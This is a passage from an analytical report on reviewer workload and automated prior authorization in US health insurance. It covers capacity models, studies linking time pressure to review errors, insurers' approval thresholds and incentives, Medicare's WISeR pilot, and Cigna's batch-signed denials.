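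In insurance, a wrong denial mostly harms the patient, and few patients appeal. A reviewer who considered only the cost to the insurer would therefore set a high threshold even with a short queue.

Reviewers adjust their speed to their workload, so an insurer can't work out how many it needs from how long they currently spend on each case. The time they spend on cases can never add up to more than the hours they worked, so a team that skims every file will always seem to have enough capacity. The calculation should instead use the time that a proper review needs.

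### When the load keeps growing

Naito's main result is that work growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds review capacity that grows by a fixed amount. For example, a team might start with 100 hours of capacity a week and 50 hours of work. If the work grows by 30% a year and the employer adds 10 hours of weekly capacity each year, the team has 110 hours of work and 130 of capacity after three years. After four, it has 143 hours of work and 140 of capacity. The weekly work increased by 15 hours in the first year and 33 in the fourth, while the yearly addition to capacity stayed at 10. Starting with more spare capacity or adding a larger fixed amount each year would delay the shortfall but not prevent it.

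In general, let g be the yearly growth of the load V × L, s the starting ratio of capacity to load, and a the capacity added each year as a share of the original. The load reaches capacity at the time t when

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at).

If the employer adds no capacity after the start, this simplifies to t = ln(s)/ln(1 + g). When the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity at the start adds ln(2)/ln(1.3), or 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4 years. Slowing growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left, which is why Naito prefers measures that limit how fast the load grows. The load also grows by about 30% a year if volume grows by 13% and time per case by 15%.

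Naito calls the underlying inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity", and the growth rates are also assumptions. The analysis is meant only for fields where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish whether an output is correct, a person or organization is accountable for errors, and anyone can submit. Naito had patent offices, courts and academic journals in mind, and excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the institution controls the caseload.

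Insurance requests only partly meet these conditions. Only some wrong denials are hard to reverse, and software can check some grounds for refusal without clinical judgment. Doctors and insurers are at least formally accountable for denials.

The last condition is the most doubtful. Doctors generally can't request a scan without a patient, and the insurer chooses which services need approval. The large differences between insurers in requests per member suggest that volume depends heavily on how a plan is run. In this respect an insurer is more like the hospital that Naito excludes than like a patent office.

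Growth has also been slower than in Naito's example. Medicare Advantage decisions rose by 6% from 2023 to 2024, and at that rate doubling review capacity would be enough for about 12 years. An insurer whose premium income grows with its membership might also be able to expand its review staff by 6% every year and keep up indefinitely. Hospital work can grow faster. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports a fourfold increase between 2006 and 2020, or about 10% a year.

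AI could bring insurance closer to the model. Doctors' offices could use it to write longer requests and to appeal refusals that they now let stand, which would raise both V and L. Insurers can also add to the load. If an insurer runs a new algorithm over claims that it used to pay automatically, its reviewers may face thousands more recommended denials even if doctors send no more requests. The insurer can reverse this increase by no longer running the algorithm on those claims.

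### What happens to quality when reviewers have less time

The inequality doesn't show how quickly quality falls as time runs short. Some of the best evidence comes from patent examiners, who get less time per case with each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 US examiners through 1.4 million applications. Each promotion cut the expected hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance fell from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest.

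As patent examiners' time per application roughly halved, their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The additional patents seemed weaker, since their owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

Promotion changes other things besides time, but the study accounts for much of this. It compares examiners with their own earlier records, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. The last two promotions also give examiners more authority to sign decisions alone, but grant rates rose at earlier promotions that added no such authority. Experience doesn't explain the pattern well either, because grant rates jumped on promotion to the top grade and then drifted down in the years that followed. The remaining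 weakness is that the researchers could not check directly whether each patent was valid, and instead assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

A patent examiner who can't give a reason to reject an application must grant it, so examiners who were short of time tended to grant applications, which took less work. For an insurance reviewer, the easier decision is usually to accept the software's recommendation. If reviewers who are short of time also tend to make the easier decision, they would wrongly deny more claims when the software recommends refusal and wrongly approve more when it recommends payment. In later work described on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, Frakes and Wasserman concluded that giving examiners more time would probably be worth the cost.

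Radiology comes closer to medical review. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate at a Large Academic Medical Center* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) compared errors with the number of brain and spine scans that specialists read in a shift. From 2014 to 2020, checks by colleagues found 643 errors, 92% of them clinically significant. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 or fewer scans, 2.6 on shifts of 29 or more, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. At these rates, a radiologist who read 80 scans in a shift instead of 19 would do about four times the work and make nearly ten times as many detected errors.

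The size of the effect is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The study covers one hospital, and its quality checks found only a fraction of all errors. It did not adjust for the length of the shift or the difficulty of the scans, although busy shifts may well have had more easy scans. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between groups that best fit their own data, which tends to exaggerate differences. They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists already advises no more than six CT or MRI examinations an hour, and its Japanese counterpart advises no more than four. The American College of Radiology has no such guideline.

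Other studies had similar findings. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* examined major discrepancies between first and second readings at a company that reads scans remotely. Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* reported that, across the study's nearly three million examinations, accuracy declined toward the end of shifts, and that long shifts and heavy worklists may have worsened the decline. Radiology Business reported that trainee radiologists at a teaching institution had nearly three times the odds of missing something on busier shifts.

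Not every study finds such an effect. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital concluded that reporting speed contributed less to errors than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) examined a sample of 1,152 notes from an Australian emergency department where the staff who take X-rays also record any injury they see. Accuracy did not fall significantly as the department's hourly workload rose, though it was always below 85% when the department averaged more than seven examinations an hour.

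That result is weaker evidence against the capacity constraint than it first appears. Brown and colleagues measured the whole department's workload, and the department had one radiographer at night, two during the day and three in the evening. Workload rose by nearly half from each of these shifts to the next, so the work per person probably did not increase. Under the inequality, quality should not fall when capacity keeps pace with volume. Their accuracy measure also counted missing and unsure notes against the service, so the low scores at busy times may partly reflect staff not writing notes.

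These studies mostly concern people working without AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects people who have already been given an AI's answer. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, the experts judged half the images under a time limit.

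The AI improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert whose initial answer was right switched to a wrong one after seeing an inaccurate AI estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the errors were larger because the experts moved closer to the AI's number. The experiment was small and covered a single task, and its time limit only simulated a busy day. Experts with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. An insurer that expands its review team quickly by hiring less experienced people may therefore gain less checking than the extra hours suggest.

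## How software decides which cases a person sees

An insurer with too few reviewers can also send them fewer cases by letting software approve more requests on its own. The criteria for sending a case to a nurse or doctor determine how much work the reviewers have and affect how many requests they refuse.

### Scores and thresholds

CVS, which owns Aetna, has used two kinds of software to approve requests, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A "rules engine" approves a request that meets a fixed set of criteria. A "predictive model" uses past decisions to estimate how likely the insurer is to approve a request. The insurer has to choose a threshold for the model's scores. Requests that score above it are approved immediately, and the others wait for a person to review them.

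Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month. The software estimates the chance of approval at 95% or more for 6,000 of them, between 75% and 95% for 3,000, and below 75% for 1,000. If reviewers read every request, they would deny 2% of the first group, 15% of the second and half of the third.

| Requests held for review | Cases reviewed | Hours at four minutes each | Denials | Share of reviewed cases denied |
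|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 75% | 1,000 | 67 | 500 | 50% |
| Scores below 95% | 4,000 | 267 | 950 | 24% |
| All | 10,000 | 667 | 1,070 | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% gives the reviewers four times as many cases and nearly doubles the denials, although the reviewers are no stricter and a person still signs every denial. Whether patients are worse off depends on the 450 extra denials. If all are correct, the insurer was paying for unnecessary care under the lower threshold. If a third are wrong, 150 patients a month lose care they would have received under the lower threshold. If the insurer raises the threshold without adding staff, the same 67 hours allow only one minute per case.

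An insurer that considered only its own costs would review a request whenever the chance of denial, multiplied by the price of the care, exceeded the cost of the review. If four minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10, reviewing a request for a $1,000 scan saves money when the chance of denial is above 1%. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022. At that price, one denial in every 1,465 requests would pay for reviewing them all. This calculation, which leaves out the harm a wrong denial does to the patient, implies that software should approve cheap care freely and send nearly all requests for expensive care to a reviewer.

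### UnitedHealthcare's "force pended" cases

In March 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee that decides which services need prior authorization saw a presentation on the "HCE Auto Authorization Model". HCE stands for Healthcare Economics, a department of the company. The model sorted requested procedures into those that could be "auto approved" and those that were "force pended", meaning held for a team of clinical and non-clinical staff. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained the committee's records, lists three of the factors that the model weighed:

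- how often the company currently denied the service;
- the service's potential for fraud, waste and abuse;
- how much the company could save by approving automatically instead of paying people to review.

None of these describes the individual patient's condition, though the model may have used other information as well.

By April, initial testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the company had validated the increase by finding contraindicating evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that is right, the model helped patients avoid procedures that were inadvisable given their medical records. Clinicians also still made the final decisions. The subcommittee's staff note that the document shows that clinicians who used the model denied requests more often, but doesn't show that the model took over denials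 from them.

But the way the model chose cases may also have contributed. If it holds services because reviewers often deny them, reviewers will see more of the cases they tend to deny. Their denials then keep the denial rates for those services high, so the model has grounds to keep holding them. The validation also seems one-sided, as the minutes describe it. Reviewers who search approved files for reasons to refuse will find some, and the minutes mention no search of refused files for evidence that supported the request. In a fairer test, new reviewers would have judged the same files without knowing the model's output or the original decision.

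The subcommittee gives no figure for the increase, so it is unclear how much the model mattered. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, although its denials of care after hospital stays rose steeply over the same period. In May 2021, committee members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the division that runs the Medicare Advantage plans. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to move some rules from automatic decision to "force pend".

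### CVS and the cost of a "mistake"

In 2019, CVS tested a model that predicted whether the company would approve a request for inpatient care. Using requests from late 2018 and early 2019, CVS calculated the financial effect of two thresholds for automatic approval. The "maximize savings" setting approved a request automatically only if the saving in staff time exceeded the expected cost of approving care that CVS would otherwise have refused. The "maximize auto-approvals" setting kept approving requests until those costs used up the savings.

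For Medicare Advantage members, the cautious setting saved a net $3.6 million, while the generous one lost more than $400,000. CVS blamed the difference on "Mistake" approvals, requests the model approved but CVS staff thought the company should have denied. These made up 1.5% of cases at the cautious setting and 2.1% at the generous one. Across nearly half a million requests, the extra mistakes cost more than $8 million.

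The main problem was admissions for care after a hospital stay. Even at the cautious setting, their mistake rate was 5.2%, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions, but only 2% of those for care after a hospital stay. This roughly matches the cost calculation above.

CVS had a legitimate reason to count these errors, since an insurer that pays for unnecessary care passes the cost on in premiums. But the model measured mistakes against the company's own past decisions, some of which may have been wrong. The government's inspector general reviewed a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. If CVS's reviewers made similar errors, the model would have counted some correct approvals as mistakes.

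CVS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it used these models only to gather and analyze data during the years under investigation. It first put the inpatient model into use in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities. The company also said that it "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically. By late 2022, it automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11% of those for admission to a facility or length of stay.

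An internal estimate from October 2022 helps explain the gap. CVS expected to save at most $13.3 million in staff costs by automating up to 174,000 initial reviews of inpatient admissions, or about $76 each. It credited 225,000 denials of this kind with saving $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. At those averages, one denial saved about as much as 145 automated approvals.

The most direct way to reduce reviewers' work is to require approval for fewer services. CVS also considered this, but according to a March 2022 meeting agenda, it "de-prioritized" a plan to cut the total volume of prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

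### EviCore's "dial"

EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna, reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. In 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that some insiders called its algorithm "the dial". The algorithm could approve a request but not refuse it. Five former employees said the company could adjust how many requests went to its nurses and doctors. If it wanted more denials, it could hold everything that scored below 95%, and if it wanted fewer, only what scored below 75%. (The thresholds in the table above are taken from this example.)

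EviCore had a financial reason to care about the setting because, under some contracts, it took on the cost of a type of care, such as an insurer's $10 million a year in MRI scans, and kept all or part of whatever it didn't spend. According to a former employee, Aetna and Cigna had both asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly answer whether it used them, and Cigna did not respond to the question. Former employees also said that when doctors or employers complained about rejections, EviCore adjusted the algorithm to approve more requests.

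A Cigna spokesperson replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce paperwork for doctors. The company said its reviewers worked separately from the teams that developed algorithms and dealt with clients, and applied the same guidelines for every client.

The former employees could be right even if all of this is true. An algorithm that can only approve requests speeds up some approvals at any setting, but the setting determines how many. Keeping reviewers apart from the sales staff protects them from pressure over a particular case, but it doesn't change which cases reach them. A reviewer who knows nothing about the threshold will still deny more requests when more doubtful ones arrive. The allegation's main weakness is that it rests largely on the accounts of anonymous former employees, which don't establish how many denials resulted from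 changing the threshold.

Raising or lowering the number of manual reviews may well be legal. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it did not appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that rewarded EviCore for cutting payments. The state laws on AI denials might not change his answer, since they mostly govern who makes the denial, and at EviCore doctors already did.

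Review can also discourage doctors from making requests. In Vermont's Medicaid program, requests to EviCore for radiology scans fell by 16% and those for cardiology scans by 38% in a little over a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect", meaning that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is checking. Doctors said the process also wears them down until they stop making legitimate ones. Reviewers can't tell from their own caseload whether the requests doctors didn't make were legitimate, because they never see them.

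### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

In January 2026, CMS began piloting a similar system of its own in traditional Medicare, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers 13 services that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. About 207,500 people in the six pilot states received at least one of these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. A different technology company handles each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington.

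CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the steps. A doctor may ask for approval in advance, or perform the procedure and let the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor first checks the paperwork. It dismisses a request without considering whether the patient needs the care if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is wrong or the service is outside the program. Otherwise, it uses its technology and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage criteria.

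The guide requires the contractor to have a clinician review a request before refusing it on medical grounds, but not before approving it. It also lets contractors refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient information, and does not repeat the review requirement for those refusals. CMS's shorter *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician's review for every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. The doctor may also perform the procedure anyway and appeal after the claim is denied.

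Since July, a second threshold has exempted doctors from review for at least a year if they submit at least ten requests and 90% are approved. CMS requires contractors to publish their criteria and lets them lower the 90% but not raise it. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) gives the company's threshold as 80%. The guide sets no comparable limit on how readily contractors' software may hold an individual request.

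### What a WISeR contractor earns from a refusal

The contractors' pay has attracted the most criticism. The companies that ordinarily process Medicare claims receive their costs for reviewing them, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. GAO is Congress's audit agency. WISeR contractors instead receive a share of the spending they avert:

payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality adjustment

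The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare already denied on medical grounds in 2025, since those savings can't be credited to WISeR. For a $1,000 procedure with a 10% discount and no quality penalty, the contractor earns $225 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

CMS points to several safeguards besides the clinician's review. A contractor can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it pays for every review. It loses the payment if the doctor resubmits successfully within 120 days or wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor for poor performance.

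These measures make it unprofitable for the contractor to refuse a patient whose doctor will persist. They do much less for a patient whose doctor gives up, because the contractor then keeps the $225 whether or not the refusal was right. Low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing CMS, so the contractor in the example would still receive at least $202.

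A WISeR contractor still gains less from each refusal than a Medicare Advantage insurer, which keeps the whole $1,000. If a review costs $10, a cost-minded insurer would hold for review any request with more than a 1% chance of denial, while a WISeR contractor would need a chance above about 4.4%. However, Medicare Advantage members can leave a plan that refuses too much, while a WISeR patient can get away from a contractor only by moving to another state or leaving traditional Medicare.

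### The first year of WISeR

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who for several years had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. The two trips took ten hours.

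Contractors are supposed to decide within three days, or two if a delay would endanger the patient, but EFF's records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* describes a report from the same state of nearly 100 patients waiting for steroid injections.

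CMS's letters, which became public in October, show that the agency knew about problems early. In February it told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, and told Zyter that the company had sent no decision letters. In March it wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". It demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer, which had missed an extended deadline for its online portal, and threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter called its problems technical and said they had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

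Much of the delay seems to have arisen outside clinical review. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. That amounts to a threshold of zero, which leaves reviewers no cases. Yet in March doctors in Ohio were still complaining of long waits, and one had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Doctors need this number to bill Medicare, and the separate claims system that creates it can take 24 to 36 hours even when everything works. The three-day limit applies only to the contractor, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, so a contractor can meet it while the doctor is still waiting.

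CMS has been slow to publish results. In June, 31 House Democrats complained that it had released no comprehensive data, according to Becker's' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Their letter, from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), asked for the numbers of approvals, refusals and dismissals in each state, and for separate timings of the contractor's decision and the tracking number. The available figures are therefore partial:

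- Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF.
- In Texas, contractors approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer told the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that it had logged 45,000 cases since May, dismissed about 22% and was approving about 80%. The 80% presumably excludes the dismissals. Volume was well above what the company had projected.

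AASM, the sleep physicians' society, reported that critics have compared the Texas figures with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because CMS chose the WISeR services for their history of overuse. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the federally run insurance marketplaces, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). That means they approved at most 87.5%, and an approval rate of 84% is not far below that. Virtix's early record is much harder to explain this way.

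The pilot has reduced the amount of care. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett's study of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, the pilot states saw use of steroid injections fall by about 15% and use of the other targeted services fall by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data covered patients with all kinds of insurance, so the decline among Medicare patients was probably larger. The sentinel effect and the delays may each explain part of the decline. Counting procedures doesn't show how many of those not performed would have helped patients.

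WISeR's future is uncertain. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would ban funding for the program. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that keeps the program running expires on December 11, 2026.

### Reviewing only what the software holds

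The argument for automatic approval is strong. Software can't wrongly deny a request that it approves, and the patient gets an answer immediately. According to Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*, AI could in theory speed up the claims that nobody would dispute. Reviewers would also have more time for the remaining requests. If software approves three quarters of them all, the same staff can spend four times as long on each of the rest.

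An insurer may use automation to save money by employing fewer reviewers. In January 2019, CVS expected requests in the division that included its Medicare Advantage members to grow by 16% that year, while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. Without more automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests to handle. CVS was developing automatic approval at the time, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations says this made the smaller team possible. Because the automation made up for lost reviewers, it did not necessarily give the remaining ones more time for hard cases.

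Reviewers may also judge a case differently when they know that software declined to approve it. In the table, half the requests below the 75% threshold should be denied by the reviewers' own standards. A reviewer who sees only requests below the threshold may come to expect a reason to refuse, even though the other half should be approved. The subcommittee's staff warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to go along with the software even if it can approve requests but not deny them. CVS said that its reviewers could see the software's results but were not instructed to read or rely on them.

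The Texas figures are somewhat reassuring, because physicians were evidently not refusing every request that reached them. If 62% of requests passed at first and 84% after a physician's review, physicians approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed at first. But the figures don't show whether the physicians disagreed with the software about the same records or approved requests because the requesting doctor had sent better ones.

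Even a reviewer who judges every held case well can't tell whether the software is holding the right ones, because nobody reads the cases it approves automatically. If an insurer trains its next model on past decisions, the model will give low scores to a service that reviewers once refused too readily, and patients who need that service will keep having to wait for a person to review their requests.

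## Bulk sign-off and time targets

When software passes a case to a doctor, the insurer still decides how the doctor reviews it and how quickly. The best-documented example is Cigna. For certain inexpensive tests, its doctors reportedly signed denials in batches, at about a second per claim. Other requests got a few minutes each, and the company tracked the doctors' output.

### How PxDx works

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed tests and treatments, with the diagnoses it thinks justify each one. A doctor's bill has one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis, and software compares the pair with the list. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director for denial.

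In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took 10 seconds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, so these three seem to have signed most of the denials.

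### Why Cigna automated cheap denials

Alan Muney, the former Cigna chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which takes a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, roughly the price of the tests under review. PxDx removed most of that cost, which made it worthwhile to deny claims that Cigna had previously paid.

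In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. The test takes about an hour and can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, and Cigna had been paying every claim for it. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed an ordinary review costing $200, the reviews would have cost more than the denials saved. Cigna acknowledged in its presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' costs, but it added the test to the list.

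Muney argued that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care, and that reviewing each denial by hand would require hiring many more medical directors. At four minutes per claim, the 300,000 denials would have needed about 63 full-time reviewers.

The savings also depended on patients accepting the decision, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, said that from a cost perspective it made sense for an insurer to deny every claim and see which ones came back on appeal.

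### Cigna's reply

In a detailed rebuttal, Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology, more than a decade old, that matches codes against the company's public coverage policies and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. Cigna said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. It said the review doesn't deny anyone treatment because it happens after the patient has received care. By Cigna's account, it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

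In its rebuttal, Cigna also said that a doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, in which case Cigna pays it automatically. According to Cigna, doctors in its network should not bill patients for claims that PxDx denies, the savings go to clients such as employers, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna added that Medicare uses a similar process but, unlike Cigna, gives doctors no chance to discuss a denial with a medical director.

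Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. If 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that Cigna did not pay automatically, PxDx must have checked about five million claims in two months. That is plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. The timing of the check also counts in Cigna's favor, since a later payment can largely make up for a wrongly refused bill, but only if somebody contests the refusal.

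Two of Cigna's points are weaker. The first is that PxDx is not AI. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was not an algorithm either, but a program that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Whether PxDx is called AI or an algorithm matters little for rules that depend on the reason for a denial. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, and many states require a doctor to make that decision before an insurer refuses to pay.

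The comparison with Medicare is also doubtful. ProPublica reported that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment of wrongly coded claims but do not refuse payment on medical grounds this way. Cigna says Medicare denies a claim administratively when the diagnosis code doesn't meet its coverage guidelines.

### What a doctor can add to a code match

A doctor who sees only the two codes can't improve much on the software, because the software is unlikely to misread a list. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

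In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of the lawsuit filed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approve a denial. Even by this account, they mostly look at information the software has already compared.

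A very low average review time doesn't prove that nobody thought about the claims. Suppose 1,000 claims pair the same vitamin D test with the same diagnosis. A medical director who studied the coverage policy for 20 minutes and then signed all the denials would average 1.2 seconds per claim. The director might have judged carefully whether the policy is sound, but would have ignored any differences between the patients.

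The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, shows why those differences matter. He had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in late 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary.

Cigna's general rule may well be reasonable. It accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes as grounds for a vitamin D test, and it cites research by the American Board of Internal Medicine that testing other patients doesn't improve treatment. But van Terheyden's doctor had a clinical reason for the test, and the result supported it. The code match evidently reflected neither. A different code might have secured payment, as Cigna's reply suggests, but ProPublica does not say which one the doctor submitted.

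When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor read his file and still upheld the denial, because his records did not already show a deficiency. By that reasoning, Cigna would not pay for the test that first finds a deficiency. Seven months after the blood test, a doctor at an independent review company examined the record and concluded that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. To add anything to a code match, a reviewer therefore needs to read the patient's record and be willing to depart from the rule.

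### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna's doctors reviewed costlier care one case at a time. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined the spreadsheets Cigna used to track this work. Their main source was Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022. Each month, Cigna sent more than 70 doctors a "dashboard" that listed how many cases each had handled.

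The dashboards for early 2022 listed a handle time for each type of task: four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its medical directors took, but Day and other former medical directors understood them as the maximum.

The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, but the reporters found a formula that reproduced it for 87% of the doctors and came within two percentage points for all but one of the others:

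score = (number of cases × handle time) ÷ time worked

A doctor who handled only prior authorizations would score 100% by completing 120 in an eight-hour day. At ten minutes per case, the highest possible score would be 40%. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors, and warned that she could lose her job. If the same formula and handle time applied then, 70% meant 84 prior authorizations a day, or 5.7 minutes each with no meetings or breaks.

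The formula gives no credit for finding a mistake. Day said that the files she received from Cigna's nurses in the Philippines increasingly contained errors. In one, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had entered the mother's name instead of the baby's. In another, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the patient had injured a hip. Day corrected both, which lowered her score. She said she and others asked managers how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, and nobody would tell them.

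Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it expects thorough, objective and independent reviews and does not let doctors "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. It said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate but did not say how. The company said the dashboard was mainly for ensuring it had enough medical directors and did not measure their individual performance. It later added that managers might use the score to discuss an unusually slow or fast doctor's work, and said it was reassessing the dashboard because of "inadvertent confusion".

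The documents support Day's claim that speed mattered. In a 2019 email, her manager listed case volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna says pay did not depend on denials or handle times. There is much less evidence on how many wrong decisions resulted. Most of Day's colleagues scored higher than she did, and some may simply have worked more efficiently. Day was willing to refuse care. Earlier in her career, she had written a policy restricting an expensive immune treatment, and she said the policy saved Cigna millions of dollars.

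Cigna and its former doctors also disagree about whether time pressure leads to denials. The company argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and perhaps a phone call. A second former medical director said denials were faster because the nurse had already drafted the wording. That doctor and Day said people at Cigna called this "click and close", but the company said it did not know the term.

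The former doctors' account fits the workflow better. Medical directors received the requests that nurses wanted to deny or were unsure about, so the quickest course was to accept what the nurse had prepared, which would often have meant a denial.

If Cigna did plan its staffing from average handle times, hurried reviews would also have made it seem to need fewer doctors.

### Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization

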